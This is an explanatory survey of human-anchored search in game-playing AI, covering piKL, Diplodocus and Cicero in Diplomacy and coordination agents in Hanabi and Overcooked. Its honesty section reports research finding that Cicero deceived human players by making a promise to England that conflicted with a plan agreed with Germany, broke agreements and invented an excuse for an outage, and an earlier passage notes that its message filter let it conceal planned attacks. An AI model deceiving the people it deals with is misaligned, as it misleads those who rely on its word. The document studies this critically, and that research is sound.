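1. The clone supplies up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players.
2. Each player i has the anchored objective as a regularized utility, Uᵢ = uᵢ − λ · KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ), where uᵢ is the player's expected final score. A value network trained on human games estimates this score from the position after the turn.
3. Every player draws an action at random from their current policy. For each candidate action, the algorithm calculates what it would have earned against the other six players' draws, and updates the action's average reward, Q(a).
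4. Each player's new policy makes π(a) proportional to exp( [Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) ).
5. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4, for 512 rounds in the main experiments. The agent then averages its policies over all the rounds and draws its real orders from this average.

The number κ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. In early rounds, κ keeps the policies from reacting too strongly to a few random draws. Once κ is negligible, the update rule becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the standard solution to the anchored objective. If λ is zero, the rule is ordinary hedge, and the clone affects only the list of candidates.

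The rewards in Q depend on the other players' policies, which are also changing, so the anchor can influence which convention the players settle on. In the Munich example, suppose the clone chooses Munich 80 percent of the time for both allies. With λ = 1, the only equilibrium has both choosing Munich about 90 percent of the time. If λ falls below about 0.225, a second stable equilibrium appears, and at λ = 0.2 it has both choosing Berlin 96 percent of the time. The anchor therefore eliminates the foreign convention only if it is strong enough. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the players' starting policies.

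### The bound on distance from the clone

Jacob and colleagues prove that the averaged policy π̄ stays within a certain distance of the clone, including in games with many players and mixed interests:

KL(π̄‖τ) ≤ (1/λ) · (R/T + D)

T is the number of rounds, and D is an upper bound on the player's reward, measured from the lowest possible reward. R is the player's regret, the total amount by which the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the policies the player used. Regret counts the KL penalty as well as the reward. With a suitable κ, R grows more slowly than T, so R/T approaches zero and the bound approaches D/λ.

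A player could always copy the clone and incur no penalty. So, apart from the regret term, a policy that departs from the clone must gain at least as much extra reward as it loses to the penalty. The extra reward can't exceed D, so the penalty, which is λ times the divergence, can't exceed D either.

The bound is a weak safety guarantee. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so D is 1, and λ = 0.1 gives a limit of 10 nats for a single turn. Within that limit, the agent could always choose an action that the clone would take once in 22,000 tries. At λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing. Real turns usually have smaller stakes, though, so the same argument gives a tighter limit. If no departure from the clone can gain more than 0.02 of expected score, the divergence at λ = 0.1 is at most 0.2 nats once regret is negligible.

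In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies are also guaranteed to approach an equilibrium of the original game, with an error of at most λ times the largest value of log(1/τ(a)). A small λ therefore gives nearly optimal play, unless the clone assigns some useful action an extremely low probability.

### Strength and prediction accuracy

Jacob and colleagues measured how accurately each agent predicted the individual unit orders in 226 human games. To measure strength, they had each agent play 700 games against six copies of the clone.

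With λ = 0.1, piKL-Hedge predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy. Unlike in chess and Go, search never clearly raised accuracy above the clone's, but the penalty prevented most of the accuracy loss that search otherwise caused.

The penalty can make an agent stronger, likely because piKL-Hedge applies it to all seven players in its calculations. This slightly restricts the agent's own choices, but it lets the agent plan against opponents who behave more like the real ones.

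The gain in strength was small against more varied opponents. In games with players drawn from a pool of eight agents, piKL-Hedge with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 percent, and a similar agent without the penalty averaged 31.3 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be partly due to chance. The clone averaged 7.9 percent, so most of the improvement over it came from search rather than the penalty.

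### DiL-piKL: different values of λ for different players

With a single λ, a high value models ordinary human play better but also makes the agent itself play more like the clone, including its mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) used distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL) to separate modeling human play from choosing the agent's own moves.

In each round of the search, every player draws a λ at random and updates their policy with that value. During real games, λ is usually 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, with equal probability. A player who draws 0.1 stays fairly close to the clone, and one who draws 0.0001 plays almost entirely for reward. The random draw represents the agent's uncertainty about whether its opponents are casual players or experts.

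The agent models everyone this way but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. The calculation assumes that the other players don't know this, just as real opponents don't know which kind of player they are facing. On the first turn, the agent raises its own λ to 0.01 and uses larger values for the others too, so that its openings are more varied and more like human ones.

With different settings, the same search can produce several familiar kinds of policy:

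| λ for the other players | λ for the agent | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation of people |
| Very high | Near zero | Best response to imitation |
| Near zero | Near zero | Equilibrium without a human anchor |
| A mixture of high and low | Low | DiL-piKL as used in play |

The original piKL-Hedge uses the same λ for every player, so changing λ only moves the agent between imitation and equilibrium. DiL-piKL can also move the agent toward a best response, the policy that scores highest against a fixed set of other players.

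With λ = 0.0001, the agent's own orders are barely anchored to human play. An advantage of 0.1 percentage points in expected score outweighs a human preference of 22,000 to 1 for a different order. Any human convention in its play must therefore come mostly from its model of the other players. For example, if it expects a neighbor to support an attack on Munich, attacking is the better move.

### Why a best response to a clone is weak

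Clones blunder more than the people they imitate, and a best response to a clone learns to depend on those blunders. The best response would be the ideal policy if the clone were a perfect model of the other players.

Suppose an attack gains 0.1 of expected score if the defender overlooks a reply, and loses 0.01 otherwise. If the clone overlooks the reply 20 percent of the time, the attack gains 0.012 on average, so a best response to the clone will attack. Suppose also that the defender loses 0.1 by overlooking the reply. Under DiL-piKL, a defender with λ = 0.1 then overlooks it only about 8 percent of the time, and defenders with the three lower values of λ almost never do. Averaged over the four values, the defender overlooks the reply about 2 percent of the time, so the attack loses about 0.008 on average.

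Scores reported by Jacob and colleagues fit this account. An earlier best-response agent averaged 69.3 percent against six copies of the clone it was designed to beat, but only 11.1 percent against six SearchBots. An agent using piKL-Hedge with λ = 0.001 averaged 58.1 percent against the clones and 20.3 percent against the SearchBots. It also had better networks, so its higher score against the SearchBots can't be credited entirely to the penalty. Still, the best-response agent lost its advantage against opponents that didn't make the clone's mistakes.

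### Training Diplodocus

Better search doesn't help much if the value network evaluates the resulting positions inaccurately. When Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL with networks trained only on human games, it scored little or no better than ordinary hedge. They therefore built the search into self-play, in a method called RL-DiL-piKL, and named the resulting agent Diplodocus.

Training begins with a clone built from about 46,000 games on webdiplomacy.net. The clone learns only from the actions of the top half of rated players and skips turns on which a player ran out of time. Its value estimates initialize the value network. A copy of its policy becomes the proposal network, which suggests candidate actions, and the original clone remains the anchor.

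The program then plays against itself. On each turn, the proposal network supplies up to 50 candidates per player, and DiL-piKL computes a policy for each player. Each player acts according to a randomly chosen λ, so the games include both humanlike and more calculating play. The program trains the value network to match the scores the search calculated, and the proposal network to match the policies it found. The anchor and the list of λ values stay fixed.

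This gives the value network better games to learn from. Some defensive positions, called stalemate lines, can hold indefinitely if the defenders play accurately. In games between clones, defenders often blunder and lose these positions, so a network trained on those games would undervalue them. Players in RL-DiL-piKL's training games blunder less but still follow human conventions.

The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. Both versions used the same search settings during real games, so the difference between them comes from training.

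### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, to discourage collusion.

Each agent played 50 games. The researchers entered DORA, the two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, an approximate best response to the clone. BRBot learned by self-play in which one player had no penalty for departing from the clone and the other six played almost exactly like it.

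| Player | Elo rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Fifth-ranked player, a person | 5 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The Elo ranking covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. It adjusts for opponents' strength and for the starting country, since some countries have an easier position. Two people had higher average scores than either version of Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other played one.

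Diplodocus's average scores are well above the 14.3 percent that an average player would score. Diplodocus-High's 4-point lead over BRBot is much less certain, because the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament doesn't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot, but they conclude that it plays at least at the level of the experts in this group.

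Games between programs strengthen the tournament's evidence against the best response. In a mixed population of mostly humanlike agents, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29 percent and Diplodocus-High 28 percent, compared with 18 percent for BRBot and 13 percent for DORA. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. However, several agents in that population also used DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus.

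The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Games were supposed to end at a random time within a known range, and the agents had trained with this rule. The error affected both people and agents, but it makes small score differences even harder to interpret.

### What the experts thought

Three expert players then reviewed the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. Each expert received seven games from each agent, one for each starting country, for a total of 28.

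All three experts picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. Two considered Diplodocus-Low the strongest, and one of them called its play "exceptional". The third found it "very weak" and preferred Diplodocus-High. One expert also ranked BRBot above Diplodocus-High in strength. The experts reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

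The experts' comments on the other agents are more specific. They said DORA attacked too many neighbors at once and, in one game, attacked its only ally. One expert thought it misjudged what people were likely to do, and noted that it repeatedly seemed to expect a hostile neighbor not to attack. One would expect such mistakes from an agent that had learned from partners with different conventions.

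BRBot had good tactics but cooperated poorly. It sent friendly signals to every player at once, which made the signals meaningless, and sometimes supported moves that would make it lose supply centers. Such behavior might work against a clone that responds to each signal mechanically, but people noticed the pattern, and one expert found it "a little duplicitous".

Diplodocus also had weaknesses as an ally. Two experts thought Diplodocus-High kept pursuing an alliance after the other player had rejected it, or did little to seek cooperation. One of them judged it the most humanlike agent but the one they would least like to work with.

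### Drift from human play during training

The researchers also tracked how agents changed during self-play. They measured each agent's strength by its average score against six copies of HedgeBot, a humanlike search agent, and its similarity to human play by how accurately it predicted moves in about 630 human games that the clone had not trained on. Every agent used the same search settings in these tests, so the differences came from training.

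Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training while still predicting human moves accurately. DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures. DNVI, a version of DORA that starts from a human-imitation policy but has no penalty for departing from it, became less accurate as training continued.

A third version, DNVI-NPU, took its candidate actions from the original clone throughout self-play and updated only the value network that influenced later games. In the mixed population of agents, DNVI averaged 15 percent and DNVI-NPU 20 percent, compared with 28 and 29 percent for the two versions of Diplodocus. All four had the same network architecture but used different search methods in those games. Restricting the candidates to likely human actions helped, but an agent can still consistently choose the least human action on the list. The penalty in RL-DiL-piKL also affects which of the candidates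 players choose.

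## Cicero and Diplomacy with conversation

In standard Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs, and nothing binds them to what they say. An agent has to write messages that people understand and judge which promises other players will keep. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta system that combines a language model with an anchored planner like the one in Diplodocus.

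The 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned first from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. On its own, it could only imitate how people negotiate. In Cicero, the planner chooses what to do and what to propose, and the language model writes messages based on that plan.

### An anchor that changes with the conversation

Diplodocus's anchor predicts human orders from the board and recent moves. Cicero's anchor is a clone that also takes messages as input. It predicts every player's orders from what one player can see, including that player's private conversations. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the clone usually gives the withdrawal a higher probability, because people who write such messages often withdraw.

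The KL penalty now discourages orders that people would rarely give after such a conversation, so the anchor ties moves to human expectations about promises.

The anchor also makes a language model trained on human conversations usable in planning. The training data contains few conversations about plans that no person would propose, so the model would discuss such plans badly. With the anchor, the model mostly has to discuss the kinds of plans that people do propose.

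### One turn, from messages to orders

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would gain by stopping. Cicero has suggested a truce. England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. The turn then proceeds as follows:

1. The clone updates its probabilities in light of the reply. The program collects likely orders from the clone and from a policy trained by self-play, then keeps the 35 sets of orders per player that the clone rates most likely.
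2. The planner runs DiL-piKL for Cicero and one other player at a time, because England can't react to what Cicero has told Germany in private. It predicts an 85 percent chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea.
3. Cicero combines its predictions for all six opponents and picks the orders with the highest value of u(a) + λ · log τ(a). Its fleet will go back to the North Atlantic, and its armies will start to leave the coast.
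4. The plan becomes an intent, which consists of orders for Cicero and orders for the recipient of the message. Cicero's part is what it currently plans to do. For England's part, the program considers orders that England is likely to give and that people would be likely to discuss, and picks the ones that are best for Cicero.
5. The language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent, and filters reject the bad ones.
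6. New messages lead to new plans. When time runs out, Cicero submits the orders from its latest plan.

The formula in step 3 is the usual anchored objective for a policy that always picks one action a, since the KL divergence of such a policy from τ is −log τ(a). Here λ is 0.003, thirty times the value Diplodocus normally used for its own orders. With this λ, an order that people would give a tenth as often as another must have an expected score about 0.7 percentage points higher to be chosen over it.

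If all actions have the same expected score, only the anchor affects the choice among them. In a Reddit Q&A, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, explained that if Cicero were certain to lose, it would play as people do, which may include retaliating against whoever attacked it.

Other replies from England lead to different orders. If England refuses the truce, Cicero predicts a roughly 90 percent chance of an attack, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh. If England demands that Cicero also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, the planner withdraws only the fleet and keeps the armies in place to defend, because moving them would leave Cicero too vulnerable.

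### Training the intents and filtering the messages

Training the language model to write from intents required human messages labeled with the plans behind them. The orders players eventually gave are poor labels because people lie and change their minds. The researchers instead trained a model to predict orders from the conversation up to each message, and added invented messages in which both players confirmed the deal.

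They also filtered this model's training data, removing the 5 percent of turns that looked most deceptive. They judged deceptiveness by estimating how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn. On 194 hand-labeled messages, the final model's predictions included the orders under discussion 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler version.

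Intents made the messages more accurate. Experts judged 93 percent of them consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 percent for a language model given the state of the game but no intents.

Even so, many candidate messages were unusable. In games against people, sixteen classifiers trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones rejected 53 percent of them. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In tests, it caught 65 percent of the messages that contradicted the plan.

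A third kind of filter estimated how a message would affect Cicero's expected score. It reran the planner as if Cicero had sent each of eight candidate messages, and if the expected scores differed enough, it discarded the three messages with the lowest scores. This helped stop Cicero from telling a victim where it would attack. Cicero could therefore conceal a plan by not mentioning it, even though it based its messages on its actual plan.

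### Why a clone trusts cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and doesn't bind anyone. A clone's predictions tend to rely on it too heavily. In one position, the clone predicted a 94 percent chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia, which wanted the army to go to Belgium, then thanked England for agreeing to send it there. England had not agreed to this, but the clone now predicted an 85 percent chance that the army would go to Belgium.

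In human games, people usually thank each other for an agreement only when there is one, so a thank-you message predicts the agreed move without causing it. The cloned policy learns this correlation, and any player who notices can exploit it by sending thanks for an agreement that was never made.

The planner corrects this by estimating each move's value. If the clone gives Norway the other 15 percent of the probability, then at λ = 0.003 Cicero will still choose Norway when its expected score is more than about 0.5 percentage points higher.

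Cicero applies the same check to other players' promises. As in Diplodocus, the planner considers several values of λ for each player, in this case six between 0.001 and 0.3. Suppose England promises peace, the clone predicts a 10 percent chance that England will attack, and everyone else's orders are held fixed. Averaged over the six values, that chance rises to about 60 percent if attacking would raise England's expected score by 5 points, and falls to about 4 percent if attacking would lower it by 2 points. Cicero makes this adjustment without having to classify the message as a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that were likely to be deceptive.

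Games between programs suggest that the correction works. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its average score against six clones rose from 32 to 50 percent. The clones had learned that players who send many friendly messages tend to behave in a friendly way. Against six copies of Cicero, the score rose only from 14.3 to 15.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

### Learning from self-play without simulated conversations

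Cicero learned to estimate who was winning through self-play, as Diplodocus did, but simulating every conversation would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead used a clone that predicts all seven players' orders together from the board alone. In the human game records, Germany tends to support an attack on Munich in the same games where France makes that attack, because the two have talked. A joint clone reproduces this pattern without seeing the messages, and anchoring the policy to this clone preserves the pattern during training.

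An agent using the resulting value estimates scored 55 percent against six clones that coordinated their orders, compared with 47 percent when it used estimates from Diplodocus's training method, which assumes that players choose independently. Against agents that did choose independently, Diplodocus's method did better, with 26 percent to 22. Compatibility with human players depends here on modeling how they act together, which separate anchors for each player would miss.

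### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. Negotiation lasted five minutes per turn. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The person who ranked first among those 19 averaged 35 percent over 11 games.

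Those results put Cicero well above the average league player, but they don't show that it was better than the best players. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that short turns may also have helped Cicero, because people had little time to question odd messages.

Conversation improved Cicero's coordination with other players. Cicero and another player combined a support order with the matching move 2.6 times per game. The figure would have been 2.1 with the orders Cicero would have given before any messages, and 1.6 with Diplodocus-High's orders. The human players averaged 3.5.

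### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, describing it as designed never to backstab intentionally, though it sometimes "changes its mind". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the project, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*).

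In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the area against any invader, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the plan with Germany before its promise to England.

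They also found that Cicero broke agreements. It accepted a demilitarized zone with England but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero may abandon a plan it has discussed but doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The design supports this claim only for statements about what Cicero will do on the current turn, and even then some contradictory messages got past the filters.

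For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year reflected what a person might say rather than a plan Cicero had made. An intent also can't express a conditional promise, such as a promise to defend the North Sea if someone invades it. Cicero's mention of a girlfriend had no connection to any plan. It was probably an imitation of ordinary human chat, which the researchers tried to suppress by blocking about 100 words and phrases.

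Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, so their charge doesn't require that any component planned to deceive. By that standard, the North Sea exchange is a serious counterexample to Meta's stronger claims. But a few selected transcripts are not enough to establish how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more than human players.

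### Strategy and persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened. The researchers ran 24 games with two to four people each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they were playing against bots, and they entered their intended orders before negotiating. If a player's final orders included a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan, the researchers counted the suggestion as successful persuasion. They also used a language parser to detect promised moves that the sender didn't make.

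| Sender | Recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as people did. However, only about half of the flagged messages were real broken commitments, and the method can't detect a false promise of alliance, which is close to what Park and colleagues objected to. The study therefore supports Meta's account of promises about specific moves but doesn't settle the broader objection.

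People still suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. But they caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. They also lied to Cicero more often, in about 5 percent of their messages to it, compared with 2 percent of their messages to people.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players were equally skilled. For each of the seven countries, Cicero finished with more supply centers on average than people did.

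Cicero persuaded human players only half as often as humans did, so Wongkamjan and colleagues credit its success mainly to strategy. Some of this gap may arise because people distrust players they know are bots, a problem Cicero didn't face in the league.

They also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. Replacing random messages from old games with meaningful ones gained at most 0.2 supply centers on average, and the true gain could be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers.

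Talk still has some value, even between copies of Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a version that sent no messages and ignored those it received averaged 10.5 percent against six normal copies, whereas an equally strong player would average 14.3 percent. Cicero seems to have used conversation mostly to coordinate moves its planner already favored, and much less to change other players' minds.

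### General language models at the same game

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy with conversation without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the game to a model in text. With it, a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish games, and larger models played best. This setup has no model trained to imitate human Diplomacy players and no penalty for departing from human play, so any human conventions must come from the models' general training.

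Conversation doesn't always help such models. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 ended with far fewer supply centers when negotiation was allowed, although its messages nearly always matched its stated aims. The models often kept to simple patterns of communication after betrayals or new alliances, whereas Cicero would have recalculated what each player was likely to do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much of the research on language models in such games focuses on final results, so the negotiation is less understood.

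## Playing with human partners in Hanabi and Overcooked

Cicero did well mainly through strategy and didn't need to persuade many people. But in a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same score, so a program lowers its own score when its partner can't understand it. Most research on this problem uses the cooking video game Overcooked or the card game Hanabi.

### The two games

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both players see everything, so the difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

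In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and the team must play each color in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out every card of one color or one rank in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and regains one by discarding. Each card played correctly scores a point, up to 25, but under the usual rules a third mistake ends the game with a score of zero.

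Hints are too scarce to describe every card, so players give them extra meanings. Many experienced players use a color hint to mean "play this card" and a rank hint to mean "save this card". The opposite convention works equally well if both players know it.

Agents trained through self-play develop their own conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

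### Training with a clone as the partner

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained one clone on half of the games to be the agent's partner during reinforcement learning, and a second clone on the other half to stand in for people in simulated tests. The agent practiced with copies of itself at first and gradually switched to the first clone. The human data shaped the agent's partner, but the agent's only objective was the team's reward, with no penalty for departing from human play.

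When paired with the second clone, self-play agents earned far less than with copies of themselves, and often no more than a plain clone did. The clone-trained agent earned much more. The researchers recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents: a self-play agent, the clone-trained agent, or an agent from population-based training, in which many agents practice together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The clone-trained agent did best in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of its rivals in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

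The agents' behavior suggests why. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and sometimes waited beside it while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. The second clone couldn't learn to work around the self-play agents, but people did, which probably narrowed the gap.

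This method depends on the quality of the clone, which played badly in two of the kitchens. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the clone helped only because its randomness exposed the agent to more situations, not because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also add variety, and it didn't help. Later results with more varied artificial partners make this explanation more plausible.

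### Other-Play and its human partners

Other-Play trains Hanabi agents without human games. Because the five colors are interchangeable, the training program randomly relabels them for one of the players. A rule such as "red means play your newest card" then fails because the partner may see the hint as blue, so the agents learn only conventions that don't depend on the labels.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tested its method with people who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.8 points with them, compared with 9.2 for a self-play agent, although teams in this test kept their points after a third mistake. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 points with agents from other training runs, so an agent that plays well with other agents can still play poorly with people.

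In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, which they found easier to understand, more reliable and more trustworthy. The researchers had expected Other-Play to score higher and to be more popular, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

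Experienced players disliked Other-Play the most. Three people scored 24 points in a game with it, but all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. A participant whose hints went unused complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to coordinate with it.

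Relabeling the colors removes only one source of arbitrary conventions. Some Other-Play agents still use color hints to announce that they will discard their fifth card, or to ask their partner to discard theirs, and a new partner could hardly guess either meaning. Human players usually agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards, but neither agent allowed this.

### Search anchored to a clone

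Jacob and colleagues used search to improve the clone itself, instead of training a new agent to suit it. They trained the clone on about 236,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena. Before each move, a second network predicts which cards the player might be holding. The program then tries every legal move with many of these possible hands and plays each game to the end with the clone in both seats. Q(a) is the average final score after move a, and the program chooses moves with probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

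The table gives results for two copies that both search. "Sampled" means they draw moves at random from their policies, and "top move" means they always play the most probable move.

| λ | Human prediction accuracy | Score, sampled | Score, top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| 10 | About the same as the clone | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
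| 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 | 20.0 |

These values of λ are large because Q is measured in points, out of 25. At λ = 10, a one-point advantage raises a move's odds by only about 10 percent, but a move that loses 20 points has its odds cut by a factor of more than seven. The search so leaves ordinary human choices almost unchanged while making game-losing blunders much less likely.

The anchor also makes the search more accurate. Each player's search assumes that the partner will play like the clone, which is false if the partner is searching too. Without an anchor, playing the search's top move scored 22.8 when one player searched and 20.0 when both did. At λ = 0.5, adding the second searcher raised the score from 23.1 to 23.7, because both players stayed close enough to the clone for the assumption to be roughly true. Jacob and colleagues did not test these agents with people.

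### Anchoring the partner model, the training and the play

A best response to a clone has the weakness that BRBot showed in Diplomacy: it can learn to rely on the clone's quirks. In Hanabi, it may discover a strange hint that happens to make the clone play better but only confuses a person. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tried to prevent this with an agent called piKL3, which uses an anchor at three stages:

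1. **Modeling partners.** The program generates 250,000 games with anchored search, drawing each player's λ from values around 1, 2, 5 and 10. A new network learns to imitate these games and takes the typical λ as an input, so it can represent partners of different strengths. With copies of itself, it scores from 21.8 points at λ = 10 to 22.7 at λ = 1, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.
2. **Learning to play with them.** A second network learns by reinforcement learning with these partners, whose λ changes from game to game. It estimates the value Q of each move and picks the move with the highest Q(a) + λ · log τ(a), where τ is the original clone and λ is 0.1. A move that people make a tenth as often as another must therefore gain about 0.23 points more to be chosen.
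3. **Searching during real games.** People may lead the agent into positions that its training never covered, where its choices can be arbitrarily bad. A short search looks for disasters before each move. The anchor at this stage is the network from step 2, not the clone, and λ is 2. A move that this network considers a tenth as likely as another must be about 4.6 points better to replace it.

The first test had 56 players, recruited from several sites and ranging from newcomers to experts. Each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. To disguise the agents, the researchers gave everyone random usernames and delayed the agents' moves.

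| Players | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts in this setting. Its average score was 2.6 points higher, but that difference is less than one and a half standard errors if the games are independent. The experts did very well with each other, so they may have expected conventions that casual players didn't know. The test provides almost no evidence that piKL3 beats the ordinary best response. Its total lead over the best response was 25 points over 56 games, and 20 of those points came from the two newcomers, who are included only in the top row.

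In the second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the best response, and reached a perfect 25 in 32 percent of games with piKL3 and 23 percent with the best response. The p-values were 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games, so the improvement is likely but not firmly established. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three stages separately, so it is unclear whether all of them are needed.

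### A written instruction as the anchor

In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) derived an anchor from a sentence of instructions and a language model instead of from recorded games.

A game called Say-Select illustrates the idea. Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 and which are worth −1, but she can only say a number to Bob, who then picks up a ball or quits. A ball becomes worth −1 once Bob takes it. Any code that links Alice's numbers to Bob's choices can earn the maximum score, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced a different, unintuitive code in each of the two runs shown.

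The researchers then gave a language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used its predictions as Bob's anchor. All ten training runs reached the natural solution, in which Bob takes the ball that Alice names and quits when she repeats herself. The language model could not predict when Bob should quit, and Bob learned that from the reward.

For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for playing cards after color hints and another for playing them after rank hints. They asked GPT-3.5 whether the instruction called for each type of move, given the partner's last move. The anchor τ makes each "yes" move e^β times as probable as each "no" move, where β is a number they set. The agent maximizes Q(a) + λ · log τ(a), so every "yes" move gets the same bonus, λβ, over a "no" move. They reduced λ as training progressed.

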